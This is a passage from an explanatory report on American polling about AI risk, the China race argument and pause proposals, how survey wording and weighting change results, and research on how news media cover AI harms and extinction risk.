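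People who knew more about AI tended to be more cautious. The firm scored people on how well they could identify what current systems can do. Among high scorers, 77% said the possibility of AI becoming impossible to control was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 52% of low scorers. But people who worked in AI or machine learning were less cautious, and 52% of them supported unrestricted development.

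Two thirds of adults expected someone to develop superhuman AI anyway. This may partly explain why heavy regulation was more popular than a pause, since people who think a technology is coming may prefer regulating it to trying to prevent it. Daniel Colson, who runs the AI Policy Institute, drew a similar conclusion from a 2024 poll, telling a reporter that the public did not see stopping AI as an option but thought giving the industry free rein was risky.

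### Would slowing down let China win?

The main objection to a slowdown is that China would gain from it, and Trump has given this as his reason for opposing one. The objection depends on both a prediction and a judgement, and a voter can accept the first without the second. The prediction is that China would catch up or pull ahead if American companies slowed, and the judgement is that this would be worse than whatever might go wrong at full speed.

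In a June survey of 3,488 U.S. adults, 43% said it was extremely or very important for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI, according to Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026). Another 34% thought it was somewhat important, and 22% thought it was not too important or not at all important, according to the full results (Pew Research Center, 2026). The share who considered it extremely or very important was higher among Republicans (54%) than Democrats (34%), and higher among people aged 65 and over (56%) than those under 30 (26%).

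In the CBS News poll, most people said the United States must develop AI faster than China, but most also wanted development to slow down. If China doesn't slow down too, these two wishes conflict, and it matters which one people would give up.

Fox News came closest to asking this question. In December 2025, it asked 1,001 registered voters to choose between a careful approach that manages the risks of AI and rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in ten chose the careful approach, and two in ten chose rapid advancement. Men, Republicans, conservatives and voters over 65 were more likely to choose rapid advancement, but a majority of each group still preferred the careful approach.

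An AI Policy Institute poll from June 2024 gave a similar result. TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition* reports that 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans preferred a "careful controlled approach" to moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. On another question, 23% of voters wanted the United States to build powerful AI as fast as possible to outpace China. Half wanted it to use its lead to enforce safety restrictions and testing that would stop any country from building such a system.

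These questions may make caution easier to choose than it would be in practice. Voters in the Fox News poll weren't told that being careful would put China ahead, so they could choose care and assume that America would still win. The institute's careful option included keeping dangerous tools away from terrorists and foreign adversaries, which would appeal to someone mainly worried about China. None of these polls included the harder question of whether companies should slow down even if China then built the most powerful AI first.

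There is some evidence that the argument changes minds. A 2024 poll by America's New Majority Project asked people whether they preferred policies that let Americans develop AI as quickly as possible, then asked again after raising the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI. Support rose by 14 points, to 33%. That is a large effect for a single prompt, and politicians can repeat the point for months. Still, even after the prompt, two thirds of respondents did not choose the fastest route. Together, these polls suggest that between a fifth and a third of Americans accept the case for racing.

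Few Americans think the United States is ahead in AI. In Pew's survey, 36% thought China was more advanced in developing it, 12% thought the United States was, 18% considered them about equal and 33% weren't sure. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to think China was ahead (43% against 30%), yet they cared less about the United States leading, which suggests that people who think the country is behind don't necessarily want it to speed up.

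Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, told the Associated Press that she didn't understand why China's work on AI should keep Americans from being "more humane about it".

The protesters answer this objection by proposing an agreement that binds both the United States and China, but opinion is less favourable to them here. In May 2026 Fox News asked voters whether the United States should coordinate with other countries on AI regulation or act independently. They split 51% to 49%, with six in ten Democrats favouring coordination and six in ten Republicans favouring independence. The question didn't mention a pause or China. In the America's New Majority Project poll, 74% of Americans, including 66% of Democrats, did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with an agreement to limit AI development. Campaigners for a treaty would therefore have to persuade even voters who like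 cooperation that inspectors could catch cheating.

### How far the public agrees with the protesters

Protesters and most of the public think AI is moving too fast, want binding rules and distrust the people who run AI companies. But wanting a slowdown doesn't mean supporting the protests. Leaders of AI companies have also called for a slowdown, so someone who wants one could side with them instead.

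In Quinnipiac's poll, 30% chose an option much like PauseAI's demand for a temporary halt to training the most powerful systems. That is far more support than the turnout of a few hundred at the biggest marches might suggest. Many of the same people would probably also support Irreplaceable's call for a freeze until the public and Congress have set rules.

In the Future of Life Institute's survey, 30% of respondents would never allow superhuman AI. Stop AI wants a permanent ban on artificial general intelligence, a less powerful technology, and support for that is probably smaller. Respondents objected less to expert-level AI, which is closer to artificial general intelligence.

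The polls provide less evidence about support for the other demands. None of them included a question about a pause conditional on rivals joining in, which is what Stop the AI Race proposes. Such a pause might attract voters who fear losing to China, but it relies on promises from company heads, whom three quarters of Americans don't trust. In the institute's survey, 64% of adults thought that systems improving beyond human intervention were a good reason not to develop superhuman AI. This suggests sympathy for the campaign to ban recursive self-improvement, though people can think something is dangerous without wanting it banned.

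Three quarters of adults would require companies to prove that an AI system is safe before releasing it. If no company could prove this, the rule would block all new releases, creating something like a pause that the public hadn't asked for. Many supporters of the rule presumably expect companies to pass the test, as drug makers often do.

Even a strict rule of this kind would not address everything the protesters fear, because it applies to the release of AI systems and they want to stop training. A law covering only products on sale would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during internal testing.

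## Why do polls on AI risk give such different numbers?

In late September 2026, a Quinnipiac University poll found that 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Two weeks later, ABC News and its partners found that 33% saw a high risk of human extinction. Opinion almost certainly didn't move 40 points in that time, and chance can explain only a few points. Most of the gap comes from what the pollsters asked and which answers they counted.

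### Concern and likelihood

Quinnipiac asked about concern, while ABC asked about risk. People's concern depends on how bad an outcome would be as well as how likely they think it is. Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, thinks there is a more than 10% chance that AI will wipe out humanity within a decade, according to The Straits Times. Someone who puts the chance at 10% could tell Quinnipiac that she is very concerned and tell ABC that the risk isn't high, since she expects humanity to survive.

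The two polls also described different outcomes. Quinnipiac asked about the idea that AI "could potentially threaten" human survival, while ABC asked about extinction itself. People can accept that something could threaten them without expecting it to kill them.

Even questions about likelihood give different results. In an October 2025 YouGov poll of 1,770 adults for Yahoo, 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that "AI will destroy humanity", according to Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things* (2025). The following summer, in the poll that Jain describes, only 27% of registered voters thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct. Some people may take "destroy humanity" to mean the ruin of civilisation rather than the death of everyone.

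### The answer scale

Quinnipiac's 73% and Politico's 63% both include people with milder worries. Without those who were only somewhat concerned, Quinnipiac's figure falls to 38%, which is within five points of ABC's.

A headline can leave out many of the people polled. In ABC's poll, 20% saw a big chance of AI making people more productive and 38% saw little or no chance, according to The Pulse of NH. About 42% were somewhere in between or didn't answer. If the extinction question had a similar middle answer, many of the people who chose it would probably have told Quinnipiac they were somewhat concerned.

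Results also depend on whether people can say they don't know. In April, 45% of YouGov's respondents said they were concerned that AI would end the human race, and 18% answered "not sure". If the unsure had split in the same way as everyone else, about 54% would have been concerned. In Quinnipiac's poll, only about 2% gave no opinion on human survival.

Even "no answer" can mean different things within one organisation's surveys. Pew Research Center (2026) explains that when it lists "not sure" as an option, "no answer" covers only people who skip the question or refuse to answer. When it doesn't, the category also includes people who tell a telephone interviewer that they don't know.

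Three polls from 2026 on whether AI is good or bad for society show how much this matters:

| Poll | Bad or negative | Good or positive | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos, October, in The Pulse of NH | 57% | 42% | About 1% |
| YouGov, March–April | 46% | 31% | 17% neither, 8% not sure |
| Reuters/Ipsos, September, in The Straits Times | 39% | 11% | About half, unsure or no answer |

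ABC's respondents look the most pessimistic when everyone is counted, but among people who took a side, 58% were negative in ABC's poll, compared with 60% in YouGov's and 78% in the Reuters/Ipsos poll. A journalist could use these polls to report either that most Americans think AI is bad for society or that fewer than four in ten do.

In May, CBS News (2026) asked about the motives of AI companies and reported only "yes" and "no" answers. It found that 78% thought the companies were promoting AI use to gain power for themselves, and 22% did not. Some respondents presumably had no view, but the results don't show how many.

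### What people read or hear first

Pollsters often describe a subject before asking about it. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) measured how much such a description can change answers about AI. They registered their plan in advance, then ran an experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024.

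The researchers randomly assigned people to read one of three statements by a fictitious politician or no statement at all. The optimistic statement promised higher productivity and new jobs. The pessimistic one warned of fewer jobs and worse working conditions, and the balanced one combined the two. People had to answer questions about the statement correctly before they could continue.

Of those who read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene on automation and AI. The pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. Switching from the optimistic statement to the pessimistic one therefore changed the result by about nine points, less than a quarter of the gap between Quinnipiac and ABC. Most poll introductions are shorter than these three-paragraph statements, and nobody tests whether respondents have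 understood the introductions. Short prompts can still have a large effect, as the warning about China did in the America's New Majority Project poll.

Earlier questions can have a similar effect. ABC asked about extinction alongside more familiar dangers, such as hacking and job losses. People who had just called hacking a high risk might have hesitated to use the same words for something that seemed much less certain. Fox News (2026) warns in its methodology that the wording and order of questions can affect results. Readers often can't check the order because pollsters don't publish every question they ask. YouGov omitted 55 questions from the published results of its April survey.

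### The options on offer

In mid-September, Politico's poll found that 48% of Americans wanted to pause AI development, 31% wanted it to continue and 22% didn't know, as Blaze Media reports. Less than two weeks later, only 30% of Quinnipiac's respondents chose a temporary stop, but they could also choose to slow development down. Politico's poll didn't offer that option, so some people who wanted slower development probably chose a pause as the closest answer.

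When the Reuters/Ipsos poll made people choose between safety and leadership, 73% thought it more important for the United States to develop AI safely and responsibly, and 23% thought it more important to stay ahead of the rest of the world. The AP-NORC poll had people rate each goal separately, and slightly under half considered competing with China highly important. Someone who considers competition highly important, but safety even more so, would add to the figure for competition only in the AP-NORC poll.

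Support also tends to fall when a question asks about a particular step rather than a general aim. In the same Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% said slowing AI development would be a good thing, 18 points below the share who put safety first. Only 13% said it would be a bad thing, and the rest were unsure or didn't answer.

News reports can also change how a poll's options are described. Blaze Media described the choice in the Politico poll as pausing AI development or letting it continue "unabated". Common Dreams quotes Politico as describing a choice between a pause on "more advanced AI models" and "continued development". A pause on more advanced models would not affect today's chatbots, but a reader of Blaze Media might not realise that the proposal was limited in this way.

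### Easy agreement

In the Yahoo poll, 61% thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, but 63% thought it likely that AI would become so intellectually advanced that humans couldn't control it. These figures add up to 124%, so at least 24% of respondents thought both were likely.

The two statements don't strictly contradict each other, since people might lose control of a machine less intelligent than they are. But survey researchers know that some people agree with almost any reasonable-sounding statement, a habit they call *acquiescence*. Others may use "somewhat likely" to mean only that something could happen. Either habit would also inflate the 53% who said AI was likely to destroy humanity. A question that makes people choose between two opposing statements avoids acquiescence.

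People are more likely to answer this way on subjects they have rarely thought about. Future of Life Institute (2025) found that only half of Americans had thought about AI's long-term impacts with some frequency, though a majority were concerned about them. Battiston and colleagues asked people how chatbots such as ChatGPT work and offered a small payment for correct answers. Only 24% knew that chatbots use prediction techniques. Random guessing among the three options would have produced about 33%, so many people must have had a mistaken idea of how chatbots work rather than no idea at all. Opinions formed on the spot can be sincere, but a small change in a question's wording can alter them.

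### How much chance can explain

A poll's margin of error shows how far its result might differ from the true figure because it interviewed only some of the population. For a simple random sample of *n* people and a result near 50%, the usual margin in percentage points is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / *n*) × 100.

If pollsters repeated the survey many times, about 95% of the results would fall within this margin of the true figure.

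CBS News (2026) polled 2,064 adults in May 2026 and stated a margin of error of 2.7 points. The formula for a simple random sample gives about 2.2 points. The difference comes from weighting. If a sample contains too few young men, for example, the pollster gives each young man's answer more weight. The result then depends more heavily on a few people, which makes it less precise. Weighting left the CBS poll about as precise as a simple random sample of 1,300 people, more than a third fewer than it polled.

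In YouGov's April survey, the weights ranged from 0.051 to 5.017, so one person's answer could count almost 100 times as much as another's. When the average weight is one, statisticians estimate the effective sample size by dividing the number of respondents by one plus the square of the weights' standard deviation (a measure of how widely they vary). The standard deviation was 0.809, so the 1,099 respondents gave an effective sample of about 660. Putting 660 into the margin-of-error formula gives 3.8 points, the margin that YouGov published.

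Weighting also makes probability samples less precise. Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) interviewed 1,330 adults in February and March and reported a design effect of 1.68, meaning that weighting and similar adjustments shrank the effective sample by that factor, to about 790.

The same arithmetic rules out chance as the cause of the 40-point gap between Quinnipiac and ABC. Quinnipiac interviewed 1,202 adults and had a margin of error of 3.5 points, according to Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI's Potential Threat to Humanity*. ABC's margin was 2 points, or 2.8 for questions that it put to half the sample. The margin for the difference between two polls is the square root of the sum of their squared margins, which comes to 4.5 points using ABC's larger margin.

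### Who answers

The margin of error measures only how far a poll's result might be off by chance. It doesn't account for an unrepresentative sample, which can result from how the pollster found respondents.

Even a probability sample can miss some groups, because many of the people selected refuse to take part. Fox News contacts its randomly chosen voters in more than one way. In April, 751 answered by telephone and another 250 completed the survey online after receiving a text message.

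Weighting matters more when respondents are volunteers. CBS weighted its May sample by gender, age, race, education and 2024 vote. A panel can match the population on all five and still contain too many people who spend most of the day online, and their views on AI may be unusual. The published margin of error doesn't account for any such difference that remains after weighting.

Well-run volunteer panels have done reasonably well on this subject. In YouGov's panel, 65% of respondents said AI is developing too fast, compared with 64% in AP-NORC's probability sample, though the polls were four months apart. The choice of method therefore probably doesn't explain a gap as large as 40 points.

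Reader surveys are much less reliable. In May 2026, The Epoch Times, an American newspaper, invited its readers by email and social media to answer questions about AI and received 1,063 responses. *Epoch Survey Reveals Growing Concerns About Artificial Intelligence* (Pointer, 2026) reports that 91% of respondents agreed that competition makes AI companies less likely to slow down for safety. When asked whether humans could keep control of increasingly advanced systems, 69% disagreed and about 11% agreed.

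The margin formula would give 3 points for 1,063 responses, but that number would be meaningless because the newspaper's readers differ from the rest of the country, and those who answer a survey on AI probably have stronger feelings about it than those who ignore the email. The survey also asked people to agree or disagree with statements, which can inflate agreement. Some of its results may still be close to the truth. For example, 77% of respondents thought AI was likely to replace jobs and create economic insecurity, while in March Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that 70% of all adults expected AI to reduce job opportunities. But nobody could have known the reader survey was close without a proper poll to compare it with.

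The sponsor matters as well as the sample. Both AI companies and campaigners for a pause commission polls. Ipsos (2026) surveyed roughly 21,000 adults in 21 countries for Google in autumn 2025. Ipsos also conducts the ABC and Reuters polls, so the name of a polling firm doesn't show who paid for a survey. A sponsor can bias a survey without changing any answers, by choosing the subjects, writing the descriptions and publishing only the results it likes. Google's survey was titled *Our Life With AI*, while the Future of Life Institute's was largely about whether anyone should build superhuman AI.

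### Concern that doesn't affect votes

People can call many issues important when they don't have to choose among them. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% thought it very important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI. But when The Argument asked voters in early June to choose their top two issues, only 6% included AI.

Most of the 6% of voters who put AI in their top two were probably worried mainly about something other than extinction, perhaps jobs or electricity bills. Nearly all the voters who expected extinction left AI off their lists, so only about 2% of voters both expected it and listed AI.

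Data centres may be making AI more important to voters. ABC calls them a key issue in the midterm elections, and its poll found that 72% of Americans would oppose a new one in their own community. But that figure doesn't measure how important the issue is to them.

Battiston and colleagues measured salience by what people did as well as what they said. They asked people whether they would sign one of three petitions on Change.org: one optimistic about AI, one pessimistic and one balanced. Almost 43% said they would, but only around 3% of the sample signed. Part of the drop may be due to the survey's design, because the polling company allowed the link to the petitions only at the very end. Even so, a poll that asked only whether people would sign would have greatly overestimated how many were ready to act.

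### Why AI has not polarised voters

Political parties often gain by taking up issues that divide voters, but in 2024 few said much about AI. Battiston and colleagues studied why, and found that the statements they tested tended to weaken people's existing views rather than reinforce them. The optimistic statement reduced demand for government action only among people who were already pessimistic, and the pessimistic statement raised concern about job losses mostly among optimists.

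The statements didn't encourage people to act, either. The optimistic one reduced the share willing to sign any petition by 3 percentage points, and the balanced one by 3.5. Those who would still sign became more likely to choose the balanced petition. The researchers conclude that politicians have little reason to make AI a political issue, since doing so moves voters towards the middle and makes some less willing to take part. They add that nobody yet knows who will gain or lose from the technology, so parties can't tell which voters to appeal to.

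This is good evidence about party politics in 2024 but weaker evidence about the protesters. The pessimistic statement, which comes closest to a protest speech, had no significant effect on willingness to sign. It was also about jobs, and fear of extinction may have a different effect. When the researchers questioned 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, they found no remaining difference in policy preferences between those who had read different statements. Contrary to the general pattern, the statements increased polarisation among people over 65 and people who disliked technology. The paper has not yet been peer reviewed.

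More recent polls show differences between the parties, but the two sides still lean the same way. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) also describes AI as not polarised, though it finds that Democrats and Republicans differ in how far they trust scientists to protect the public's interests. In ABC's October poll, 80% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought the federal government was doing too little to regulate AI. In Politico's poll, people on the left preferred a pause to continued development by 58% to 28%, while people on the right were almost evenly divided, at 44% to 40%. A small shift in opinion on the right could leave the two sides leaning opposite ways on a pause.

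### What to check in a poll on AI

- Did people say how concerned they were, how likely they thought something was, or how it ranked against other issues?
- Which answers does the headline figure combine, and how many people chose the strongest one?
- What other options did people have, and could they say "not sure"?
- What did they read or hear before the question?
- How did the pollster find them, and when did the interviews take place?
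- Who paid for the poll, and has the pollster published the full questionnaire?

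## How does the press describe AI risk, and does the description change opinion?

Between 2022 and 2024, news organisations wrote far more about AI's effects on jobs, politics and privacy than about human extinction. In experiments, headlines about extinction made people slightly more inclined to believe that AI could cause it, but didn't reliably make them worry less about present harms. Nearly all of this evidence predates the hunger strikes and large marches of 2025 and 2026.

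### Newspapers before ChatGPT

In a *content analysis*, researchers collect articles by a fixed rule and record the same features of each one. Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, did this for 208 articles about AI that the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal published between July 2021 and June 2022. Three graduate students noted, among other things, whether each article gave more weight to AI's benefits or its drawbacks.

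Across the three papers, benefits outweighed costs in 46% of articles and costs outweighed benefits in 37%. At the Post, 50% of articles stressed costs and 29% stressed benefits. At the Times, the figures were 43% and 38%. At the Journal, a business paper, 27% stressed costs and 58% stressed benefits. The Journal supplied nearly half of the sample, which raises the overall share of articles stressing benefits.

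Most of the drawbacks the articles mentioned were fairly mundane. Just over half of the articles mentioned AI's shortcomings, such as systems that worked erratically or fell short of earlier promises. About a quarter mentioned problems of power and regulation, and another quarter mentioned bias or inequality. Five of the 208 raised the fear of mass job losses. Only a few mentioned a threat to humanity's existence, so people who relied on these papers in early 2022 would seldom have read about the danger that protesters at OpenAI now warn of. The terms "superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" hardly appeared, and writers who used them tended to complain of unrealistic expectations.

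### What changed after ChatGPT

*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) compares news coverage of AI in the six months before and the six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Its 5,846 articles came from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, including the BBC, CNN, Fox News and the Times of India. The monthly average rose from 132 articles before the release to 842 after it.

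They then used software to find sentences about AI that described danger, such as a warning or a risky situation. The share of articles with at least one such sentence rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. That is a modest change in tone, but the total number of articles also grew, so the number with such a sentence rose from about 50 a month to about 380. The true increase may be smaller, because the researchers found the articles through Google, which may favour newer pages.

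Two people also read 400 of the sentences, half from each period. AI itself was the source of the danger in about a third of the earlier sentences and about two thirds of the later ones. Many of the new dangers were specific, such as email fraud. But vague threats, with no stated cause, also roughly doubled, from 13% to 28% of the sentences by one reader's count and from 16% to 30.5% by the other's. The second period includes the open letter of March 2023, so campaigners as well as the chatbot may have contributed to this increase.

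### Which harms journalists report

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) covered a longer period and more countries, using English-language articles published by national news outlets in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, found harms in 16,312 articles, summarised each harm and sorted the summaries into categories.

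| Kind of risk | Examples | Share of the 16,312 articles |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | Job losses, fake news in elections | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related | Loss of privacy, discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive | Over-reliance on AI, harm to mental health | 14.2% |
| Content safety | Child abuse images, toxic speech | 8.3% |
| Existential | Human extinction, loss of control over AI | 7.2% |
| Environmental | Use of energy and water | 1.9% |

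An article could report several kinds of harm, so the shares add up to more than 100%. Existential risk was the fifth most common of the six. Many of the 42,853 AI articles the researchers started with mentioned no harm, so existential risk's share of the full set was even smaller, at under 3%.

GPT-4o sorted the harms only roughly. When the researchers checked its labels against their own on 1,060 summaries, it got an F1 score of 0.60, on a scale from 0 to 1 where both missed cases and false matches lower the score. They judged about 15% of its labels plainly wrong. They therefore kept only the six of their twelve categories in which the model had found at least 70% of the cases. If it missed 30% of the existential cases and made no false matches, their true share would be about 10%, still only a fifth of the share for societal risks.

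The sample may matter more, because the researchers could not read roughly three quarters of the articles they had listed, which were behind paywalls or sign-up pages or had dead links. Their results therefore describe free news sites better than subscription newspapers like those Vicsek and colleagues sampled.

### Left-leaning and right-leaning outlets

Right-leaning outlets in the 27 countries reported existential risk somewhat more often than left-leaning ones, in 9.1% of their articles compared with 6.8%. A second study by the same three researchers, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), looked more closely at politics. It compared six countries and sorted 69 US outlets by political leaning. The two studies cover the same period and use the same news database, so neither can independently confirm the other. GPT-4o did much better on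 the second study's simpler set of categories, with an F1 score of 0.90 on 300 test cases.

Across the 7,893 American articles, the outlets furthest to the right wrote more often than those on the left about the misuse of AI (43.1% of articles compared with 36.2%) and about discrimination and toxic content (36.1% compared with 24.9%). They wrote less often about economic and environmental harm (25.7% compared with 36.7%). The percentages for the outlets furthest to the right are based on only about 460 articles.

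Right-wing and left-wing outlets often used the same category for opposite complaints. Some right-wing outlets used "misuse" to mean government efforts to "make AI woke", while left-wing outlets used it to mean the spread of far-right conspiracy theories. Right-wing outlets covering discrimination reported that ChatGPT's answers were skewed against conservatives, while left-wing outlets reported on mortgage software that turned down people of colour and on a pregnant woman whom police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition match. People who give the same answer to a poll question about "bias" or "misuse" may therefore have read quite different news.

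When covering failures of AI systems themselves, left-wing outlets tended to write about weak safeguards and poor reliability, while right-wing outlets tended to write about loss of control and extinction. This fits the polling of 2023, before Democrats became the more worried party. Both studies end in October 2024, so they can't show whether the outlets later switched emphasis too. They also can't show whether readers took their views from the news or editors chose stories to suit their readers.

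The American articles also covered misuse (31.1%) more often than failures of AI systems (20.0%). This matches Quinnipiac's finding that more people fear human misuse of AI than autonomous agents.

### AI as something nobody can stop

João Magalhães and Rik Smit read articles on AI that the New York Times, De Volkskrant in the Netherlands and Folha de S.Paulo in Brazil published between June 2020 and September 2023. According to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, they found a recurring idea that AI is bound to transform society, though nobody knows how, which they call "open-ended technological inevitability". All three newspapers compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate change, and described struggles over it among governments, companies, experts and citizens.

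A frame includes a remedy as well as a problem. If journalists treat more powerful AI as inevitable, the only remedies left are to regulate it and adapt to it, and a pause looks unrealistic before anyone has argued against it. Magalhães thinks journalists have ended up "serving the interests of Big Tech" in this way, and says they should have given more space to people who call for radical resistance.

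Most Americans in the Future of Life Institute's survey also expected someone to develop superhuman AI. News coverage may have helped to persuade them, but Magalhães and Smit didn't measure how the articles they studied affected readers. People could have reached the same conclusion from the sums companies were spending. Comparing AI to nuclear weapons doesn't necessarily suggest that AI is inevitable, since governments have signed treaties to limit those weapons.

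The American newspaper articles that Vicsek and colleagues studied rarely cited activists. Eight of the 208 articles cited them, while 155 cited people from companies. Seven of the eight that cited activists stressed AI's drawbacks.

### Too much hype, or too much panic?

Rasmus Nielsen, then director of the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at Oxford, says in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* that reporters too often repeat what companies tell them. The institute's study of British news in 2018 found that nearly 60% of articles on AI were about companies' products, initiatives or announcements. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. Nielsen also cites a review of 30 studies, most of which found that coverage was favourable to AI and presented it as an economic story. He acknowledges that most of these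 studies predate the generative AI boom.

The American newspapers provide some support for him. Vicsek and colleagues found that 71% of the 52 articles whose only sources had a stake in the AI product under discussion, whether they worked for a company or a university, stressed benefits, compared with 12% of the 41 articles that quoted no such person. This gap doesn't prove that the sources shaped the stories, because an article's subject could determine both its sources and its tone. A reporter covering a product launch will naturally call the people who built the product, while one covering a wrongful arrest will call a lawyer.

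Vicsek and colleagues found less support for the claim that the press hypes AI. Most of the articles contained neither grand promises nor talk of disappointment, and disappointment was more common than grand promises. Reporters also added criticism of their own. Among articles that quoted only interested parties, 38% at the New York Times still stressed drawbacks, compared with 7% at the Wall Street Journal. The evidence therefore supports Nielsen's complaint more strongly for the choice of sources than for the tone of the articles, which became more alarmed after ChatGPT's release.

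Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has studied technology coverage for two decades, makes the opposite complaint in Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*. She says the media were "flooded with doomsday scenarios" after ChatGPT's release, citing a June 2023 TIME cover with the words "THE END OF HUMANITY". She attributes this to commercial incentives, and points to a Guardian journalist's report that an article on worst-case scenarios for AI had five times as many readers as one on best-case scenarios. She also cites a study of British headlines from early 2023, in which only 13% were about positive uses of AI.

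That last figure is weak evidence of panic about extinction, because a headline that isn't positive may be neutral, or may be about students cheating in exams. Existential risk also appeared in only 7% of the articles on AI's harms, which suggests that doomsday scenarios didn't dominate the news for long. But the 7% is an average over almost three years, which could hide several months of intense coverage in 2023. Weiss-Blatt says that the mood later shifted from threat to opportunity. Counting articles also gives a magazine cover the same weight as a short item that few people open. Her description may fit the most popular stories of 2023, but not AI news in general.

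Many warnings of extinction from AI come from people in two overlapping movements. The rationality movement began in online forums about how to reason better, and effective altruism urges people to give their money and time where they calculate it will do the most good. Weiss-Blatt also complains that reporters seldom mention either movement, or the billionaires Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, who have helped to fund hundreds of organisations concerned with extinction from AI. She wants reporters to say who is giving a warning, what ideas it rests on and who pays for that person's work.

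Readers would benefit from knowing who paid for a warning about AI, and Vicsek and colleagues' results suggest that they need the same information about people who praise AI. But this information can't show whether a warning is true. The warnings have also spread well beyond the two movements.

A single news story can deserve both complaints, that it repeats an industry claim and that it spreads alarm. In May 2023, heads of AI companies joined scientists in signing a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. A reporter who printed the statement without asking any questions did both.

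### Do stories about extinction distract from present harms?

Some researchers who worry about AI's present harms think that talk of extinction does damage even when it is sincere. In 2023 the scientific journal Nature published an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to such critics, quotes the editorial's view that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". *AI and the falling sky*, a peer-reviewed article, argues that extinction grabs headlines and so draws attention away from harms that are already happening. It adds that technology leaders have a conflict of interest when they lead public debates on ethics.

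In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether descriptions of AI risk change readers' opinions. They ran three experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people recruited through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

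In each experiment, one group read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' reading would differ only in topic.

In the first experiment, participants then rated how likely AI was to cause various outcomes or be capable of causing them. The researchers realised that this question combined several ideas, so they later added separate questions on how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the average ratings.

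| What people rated | Experiment and scale | Change in points | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | Third, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | First, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | Third, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
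| Likelihood of present harms | Second, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | Second, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A P value is the probability of getting a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually want it below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance and adjusted their P values upwards, because with that many tests a few would fall below 0.05 by chance.

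If extinction stories distracted people from present harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. Only one did, in the second experiment, where people who had read about extinction expected the impact of present harms to be 0.42 points smaller, and the adjusted P value just missed the usual threshold. The larger third experiment didn't reproduce this. The true change there was probably between a fall of about 0.2 points and a rise of about 0.4, so any distraction was small. However, the third experiment had no British participants, so an effect in Britain is still possible.

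The headlines also changed beliefs about extinction only a little. A rise of 0.28 points is about 7% of the range of a five-point scale. In the third experiment, every group still rated present harms as more likely than existential ones, and rated AI as more capable of causing them. The order was the same in ABC's October 2026 poll.

In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes cautiously concluded that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present problems. She and Gilardi measured opinions just after people read five sober headlines. A lurid magazine cover or months of coverage might have a different effect. The headlines' effect could also fade within two months, as the effect of politicians' statements did in an experiment by Battiston and colleagues.

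The experiments also do not test part of the critics' argument. Newspapers have limited space and parliamentary committees hold a limited number of hearings, so editors and legislators who focus on extinction may neglect discrimination, even though the public cares about it as much as before. To test this, researchers would have to follow what newsrooms and parliaments do over several years.

### Do warnings of extinction put people off?

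Some people who want action on extinction risk think campaigners should talk about other risks instead. In the preprint *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that three years of prominent warnings have failed to produce a mass movement, and that warnings about jobs and children would work better. The four writers work for the Seismic Foundation, the Centre for Future Generations and Blue State, which all do advocacy or campaign work.

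They give three psychological reasons. People avoid reminders of their own death, and tend to defend their existing beliefs when they get one. People underestimate exponential growth, so rapid AI self-improvement feels unrealistic. And people engage most with information they can connect to their own lives, so the loss of a child, which any parent can imagine, engages them more than an AI takeover, which nobody has lived through.

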